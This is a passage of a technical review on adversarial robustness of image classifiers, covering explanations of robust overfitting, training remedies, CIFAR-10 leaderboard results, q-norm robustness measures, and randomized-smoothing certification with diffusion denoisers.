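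$$a^2 + (1+\epsilon^2)\,b^2 + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\epsilon^2}{\pi}\, b^2\,(a^2+b^2)}$$

Without an attacker, ε is zero and the two errors count equally. As ε grows, b matters more, because it is the part the attacker can exploit. A mild ℓ2 penalty reduces b faster than it increases a, so a model that stops short of fitting the data perfectly is more robust, even though it does no better on unaltered inputs. For linear models, stopping early has a similar effect.

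The analysis gives a clear reason why overfitting might reduce robust accuracy without reducing ordinary accuracy, as in the CIFAR-10 curve. However, the setting it analyzes is very different from deep networks, and it concerns only the perfect fit that gradient descent finds. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) notes that earlier theory of this kind leaves open whether some other perfect fit would be more robust.

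*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* offers a third account, based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. It follows a CIFAR-10 network that was most robust at epoch 108 of 200 and relied increasingly on these features up to then. Wheels help to rule out birds and frogs, but they also raise the network's score for "truck" on a picture of a car, which increases the loss when the label assigns all the probability to "car". Late in training the network gave the shared features less weight, and robust accuracy fell.

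Lee and Chung (2026) give the most detailed recent account in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six methods and ten random seeds, and examined each network at its most robust point. For ResNet-18, a fairly small design, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For the largest design, the number was 1,559. Lee and Chung call an image "robustly unlearnable" for a design if all 60 networks of that design misclassified it.

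They then proved, for a simplified two-layer network, how a few such images could do the damage:

1. Most images contain a feature that the network can represent. It learns this feature early, and these images then produce almost no further updates.
2. The unlearnable images contain only a feature that the network cannot represent, so their loss stays high and they go on producing updates.
3. The network can reduce that loss only by memorizing the random noise in those images.
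4. An attacker can then exploit its sensitivity to noise, even on new images that contain the learnable feature.

Robust test error in this model tends to zero when there are no unlearnable images, but even a small share of them keeps it near 50% or above. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones, robust overfitting grew with the share replaced, as the theory predicts.

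They also tested distillation from a robust "teacher" network as a remedy. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points between its peak and the end of training when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, but by only 0.5 points when the teacher was unsure about them. The effect of the teacher's confidence could explain why more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

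This is probably the best current explanation, and it fits well with Dong and colleagues' evidence about hard images. It fits less well with Rice and colleagues' earlier finding that robust overfitting hardly shrank as networks got wider, even though larger networks have far fewer unlearnable images. That finding doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires only a few such images, but it means their number alone can't determine how bad the overfitting gets. The question is still open, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several other recent explanations, including ones based on the stability of training and on the complexity of what a network must represent.

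### Remedies that overturned the 2020 findings

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced a training method that attacks the weights as well as the images. Before each update, the trainer shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, then computes the update from the shifted weights. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. Dong and colleagues later compared four measures that might predict the gap between robust training and test accuracy, and found flatness the most reliable.

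The clearest reversal concerned data augmentation, the family of techniques that includes cutout and mixup. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, combined it with weight averaging. Alongside the network in training, they kept a second set of weights θ′, updated at every step by

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

with τ = 0.999, and tested the averaged network. Averaging works best when the networks being averaged are all good. Under robust overfitting, the later ones are poor and gradually spoil the average. Mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, keep robust accuracy from falling late in training, so the average goes on improving. With CutMix, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 60.07%, from a previous best of 57.14% without outside data.

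Rebuffi and colleagues said that this contradicted Rice's paper and two others, but the contradiction is limited. Without weight averaging, they too found that cutout and CutMix did no better at their best checkpoint than ordinary cropping, as Rice and colleagues had reported for cutout. They overturned the natural inference that augmentation had little to offer robust training. They also kept the 2020 advice, choosing their checkpoints with PGD on 1,024 held-out images. The practice remains in use. Pan, following a 2026 benchmark, selects checkpoints by PGD on validation images after every epoch.

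The 2020 finding about extra data has held up best. In experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues, adding 500,000 pseudo-labelled images eliminated robust overfitting in a larger network. Researchers have since moved from collected photographs to images made by generative models, which can supply enough that a network rarely sees the same image twice and so has little opportunity to memorize it.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2026

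RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack. Some of its CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ changes of about 8/255 are as follows; the two numbers after each network are its depth and width factor:

| Training | Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Madry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 53.08% |
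| PGD with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 53.42% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 56.17% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% |

Early-stopped PGD is level with TRADES here, though PGD used a network twice as wide. Most of the later progress came with generated images and larger networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), holds the record. Their recipe also uses weight averaging, slightly softened labels and the TRADES loss, which is still in use even though the comparison with early-stopped PGD removed most of its apparent advantage.

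That record seems to have stood for two years. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in this category of the leaderboard, all from 2018 to 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the Bartoldson network first. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is about 42.7%.

More data and computing power may not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to the results:

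$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. B′ and E′ depend on how realistic the generated images are, and A, α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the one in TRADES). The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E′ remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors.

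In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy on attacked test images is about 90%, because roughly a tenth of all those images no longer fitted their original labels. An attack within the 8/255 limit can make a small, blurry picture of a horse stop looking like a horse. The usual score counts a network as wrong on such an image even if it gives the answer a person would, so 100% robust accuracy at this limit is not a sensible target.

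## Measuring and certifying robustness, 2021 to 2023

A PGD test doesn't measure how common harmful changes are, and it can't prove that none exist. Rice worked on measuring how common they are in a 2021 paper, and on classifiers with provable guarantees in a 2022 paper.

### Between random noise and the worst case

A network can classify noisy images well and still fail against an attacker, because random changes to thousands of pixel values rarely line up with the direction that raises the loss. Researchers had therefore used two measures, the average loss over random changes and the highest loss over all allowed changes. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice and colleagues argued that people probably want something in between. The highest loss may depend on a tiny fraction of the allowed changes, and the average can hide a small group of harmful changes that is still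 large enough to matter.

They put both measures on one scale, the q-norm of the loss:

$$\|\ell\|_{\mu,q} = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\,\ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)^q\,\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

Here μ is a probability distribution over changes, such as the uniform distribution over the allowed set, and 𝔼 is the average over μ. The q-norm summarizes losses and is separate from the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms that limit the size of a change. At q = 1, the q-norm is the average loss. As q rises, the largest losses count for more, and as q tends to infinity, the q-norm tends to the maximum loss.

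If four equally likely changes have losses of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average of the q-th powers is always 1/4, so the q-norm is (1/4)^(1/q). That is 0.25 at q = 1, 0.5 at q = 2, 0.71 at q = 4 and 0.99 at q = 100.

### Estimating the q-norm

Nobody can compute the average over all changes exactly for a real network. The obvious way to estimate it is to sample random changes, average the q-th powers of their losses and take the q-th root. This works at q = 1 but badly at high q, where the result depends almost entirely on rare changes with high losses. If one change in a million has a loss of 1 and the rest have losses near 0, the true value at q = 100 is about 0.87. But 500 random samples will miss the high-loss changes 99.95% of the time, giving an estimate near 0.

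Rice and colleagues used path sampling instead, a technique from physics and statistics that moves gradually from random changes towards harmful ones:

1. For each number t between 0 and q, define a distribution p(δ | t) that favours harmful changes, with probability proportional to μ(δ) times the loss to the power t.
2. Draw a change at t = 0, where the distribution is just μ. Then raise t to q in equal steps, drawing another change at each step, starting from the last one.
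3. Take the geometric mean of the losses of all the changes drawn.

With losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, the sampler picks the harmful change 25% of the time at t = 0, 77% at t = 1 and 97% at t = 2. The geometric mean is the right summary because of an identity:

$$\log \|\ell\|_{\mu,q} = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p(\cdot|t)}\big[\log \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\,dt$$

For pixel changes, they drew the samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the change as a moving particle. The gradient pushes the particle towards higher loss, random momentum keeps it exploring the allowed set, and it bounces back when it reaches the edge. For rotations and crops, which had no usable gradient in their setup, they used random trial steps.

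They compared three CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03. The figures are average losses, so lower is better, and the last column gives the loss under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
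| Adversarial, ten-step PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network has the highest loss on random changes. At q = 10 its loss is lower than the standard network's, and by q = 100 it is the lowest of the three. Simple random sampling would have hidden much of this, since it estimated the standard network's loss at q = 1,000 to be 1.216, about a quarter of the path-sampling estimate.

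They also tried training on the q-norm, with some success on MNIST. A network trained on path-sampling estimates at q = 1,000 had a loss of 1.646 under PGD, compared with 3.488 for one trained on random samples with the same number of iterations. A network trained with PGD had a much lower loss under PGD, 0.270, but a higher loss on random changes, 0.039 compared with 0.024. At q = 10, path sampling did worse than random sampling. On CIFAR-10, estimating the q-norm well enough for every training image took too much computation.

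### What an intermediate q means for a real threat

It is hard to say which q matters. If a fraction p of the changes have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the q-norm is p^(1/q), which equals one half when p = 2^(−q). That fraction is about one in a thousand at q = 10 and one in 10^30 at q = 100.

The effect of a given q also depends on how many numbers the attacker can alter. In CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, a block of changes half as wide as the allowed set in each value fills only 2^(−3072) of the set. A loss of 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere therefore gives just 0.12 even at q = 1,000. This may be why the losses in the q = 1,000 column are still far below those in the PGD column. Flips, small rotations, scaling and crops take only a few parameters to describe, and for these the standard network's loss at q = 1,000 was 4.889, fairly close to the worst loss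 found, 5.625.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) makes a similar objection. It finds no clear relationship between q and the robustness of the resulting network, which makes q hard to choose, and adds that the norm is too hard to compute efficiently in training.

The average loss or the probability of failure seems the natural measure for a camera that tilts at random, but an attacker who can follow gradients searches for the worst case, however rare it is. A middle value of q might represent an attacker with limited time or few attempts, but Rice and colleagues give no way to calculate q from those limits. The scale is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for stating how safe a network is.

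*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) estimates the probability that a network keeps its answer under random noise, which is easier to interpret. Someone must still choose the noise distribution, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for cases where that distribution is unknown.

### Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

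A certificate guarantees that no change to an image up to a given size alters the classifier's prediction. Randomized smoothing can provide one even for networks too large for the exact checking that Wong and Rice had used on MNIST, because it uses only the network's outputs. It builds a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common prediction.

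In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how far an attacker can move the image, in ℓ2 distance, without changing that answer. In its usual simplified form, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$$

where p_A is the probability that the network gives the top class on a noisy copy, the underline marks a lower bound on it, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ = 0.5 and the lower bound is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. With a bound of 0.9 the radius falls to 0.64, and at 0.5 it is zero.

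The guarantee holds because moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and if r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the top class's share drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a move of 0.5 can lower the share to 91% at worst. A move of 1.16 can lower it to 50%, at which point the prediction could change.

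The exact value of p is unknown for a neural network, so the certifier counts votes over 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of the image and computes a lower bound on p, typically with 99.9% confidence. Even if 10,000 votes all agree, the bound is only about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. Proving a larger radius usually requires more noise, which makes the image harder to classify.

### Denoising with a diffusion model

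An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images. Cohen's group trained their classifier on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 67%. Salman, Sun and colleagues put a denoising network in front of an existing classifier in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020). This method required training the denoiser but not retraining the classifier, and its certified accuracy at the same radius was 33%.

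Carlini and colleagues realized that good denoisers already existed. A diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, learns to remove noise from training images at a wide range of noise levels. For each noisy copy, their method works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion model's matching noise level. At timestep t the model expects an image multiplied by √α_t, plus noise of variance 1 − α_t. The two match when σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, so σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale requires α_t = 0.8. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t.
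3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with an off-the-shelf classifier.

The votes and the certificate then work as before. Diffusion models normally generate an image over hundreds of small steps, but a single step worked better for this purpose. The full process adds fresh noise at each step and fills in plausible details that may belong to a different object, while the single-step image is blurry but mostly faithful. A newer sampler that adds no fresh noise beat single-step denoising on CIFAR-10, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

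Training the diffusion model on a wide range of noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, an off-the-shelf classifier reached 60.1% accuracy when the images were first cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT-large, a 305-million-parameter classifier, and retrained neither. They tested 1,000 images with 10,000 noisy copies each. Certified accuracy, by ℓ2 radius, was:

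| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Best earlier method | – | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

The zeros follow from the 3.2σ limit. At a radius of 0.5, the gain over earlier work is 14 percentage points, and accuracy on unaltered images is also much higher. The new and earlier figures are each the best over several noise levels, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but no single classifier in the table reaches both 71.1% at 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0.

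According to the paper's text, its method leads at radii up to 2 and trails by seven points at radius 3. But its table shows an earlier method slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2, and ten points ahead at 3. Carlini and colleagues suspect that, under heavy noise, the diffusion model generates details of the wrong class.

Some of the gain came from extra data, since the classifier had learned from more images than the earlier methods used. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7% certified accuracy on that dataset at radius 0.5, compared with 63.0% for one with extra pretraining. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10-only classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%, above the 60.4% of the best earlier method without extra data. The method is therefore not quite "free" without extra data, because it needs some training to outperform that earlier method.

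### Cost and scope of the guarantee

Certification is slow because every noisy copy has to go through both models. Carlini and colleagues report an ImageNet running time of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, in batches of 32. If that means 1.5 seconds per copy, processing 10,000 copies of one photograph would take over four hours. If it means 1.5 seconds per batch, which seems more likely for models of this size, it would take about eight minutes. A prediction without a certificate can use far fewer copies.

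The guarantee also covers only small ℓ2 changes. An attacker who spreads a change of ℓ2 length 0.5 evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet input can move each by only a third of a brightness level, on a scale of 256 levels. The usual ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows changes up to twelve times as long.

A certificate also applies to whatever image the model receives, even one that has been tampered with. If an attacker has already moved a photograph beyond the radius and changed its label, the wrong label can also be certified. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certification is not yet ready for meaningful use in real applications. They worry that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that users who see the word "guaranteed" will expect more security than they get.

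### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

The claim that any pretrained classifier will work has not held up well. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. The classifier therefore receives images unlike its training data, especially at high σ. They used a PGD-like search to find noise that causes misclassification after denoising, and fine-tuned the classifier on that noise.

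On ImageNet, with a smaller classifier than BEiT-large, this gave 74% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The original method gave 62% without fine-tuning and 68% with ordinary fine-tuning. They certified only 100 images, so the gain over ordinary fine-tuning amounts to six images. The results on 500 CIFAR-10 images support the same conclusion. At radius 1, certified accuracy was 23.0% without fine-tuning, 42.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 46.6% with theirs.

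Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one model to denoise and classify in a single prediction. It beat diffusion-based methods on ImageNet by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, while reducing the computation needed for inference by a factor of 85. It improved on the 2022 method where that method was weakest, but lost the convenience of ready-made models. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) kept the ready-made models and guided the denoising over several steps, with gains at high noise levels.

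Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the thousands of runs in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They run the network once, approximate how noise would spread through it, and draw samples from a simple probability distribution over the classes. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. But the confidence bound covers only the sampling from that approximate distribution, so the certificate also depends on how good the approximation is.

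A 1-Lipschitz network is a deterministic alternative to randomized smoothing. Its output can never move further than its input does, so the lead of the top class gives a certified radius in one run, with no chance of a sampling error. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1. That was a record for this type of network but well below the 54.3% in the 2022 paper.

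Hu and colleagues also encountered robust overfitting, citing Rice's 2020 paper. On small image datasets, their larger networks became more accurate on unaltered images, but certified accuracy fell. They added generated images to counter this.

### The 2021 workshop papers

Rice also contributed to two workshop papers on related defences. *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping* (Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2021) dealt with patches, which the ℓ2 guarantees don't cover. Its method classifies random crops of an image and takes a majority vote. A patch can affect only the crops that overlap it. In a 32-by-32 image, a 5-by-5 patch touches at most 144 of the 625 possible 8-by-8 crops, or 23%, so it can't overturn a lead of more than 46 percentage points in a vote over all the crops. The method improved on earlier patch defences in both certified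 accuracy and speed. Rice was fourth of five authors.

*Empirical Robustification of Pre-Trained Classifiers* (Norouzzadeh, Lin and colleagues, 2021), on which Rice was fourth of seven authors, adapted denoised smoothing by removing the voting. The researchers put an image-to-image network in front of a fixed classifier and trained the network both to reproduce the image faithfully and to make the combined system withstand attacks. The method was more accurate under attack than denoised smoothing and did not need many runs per image. The same network also partly protected other classifiers. Unlike smoothing, the method does not provide a certificate of robustness.
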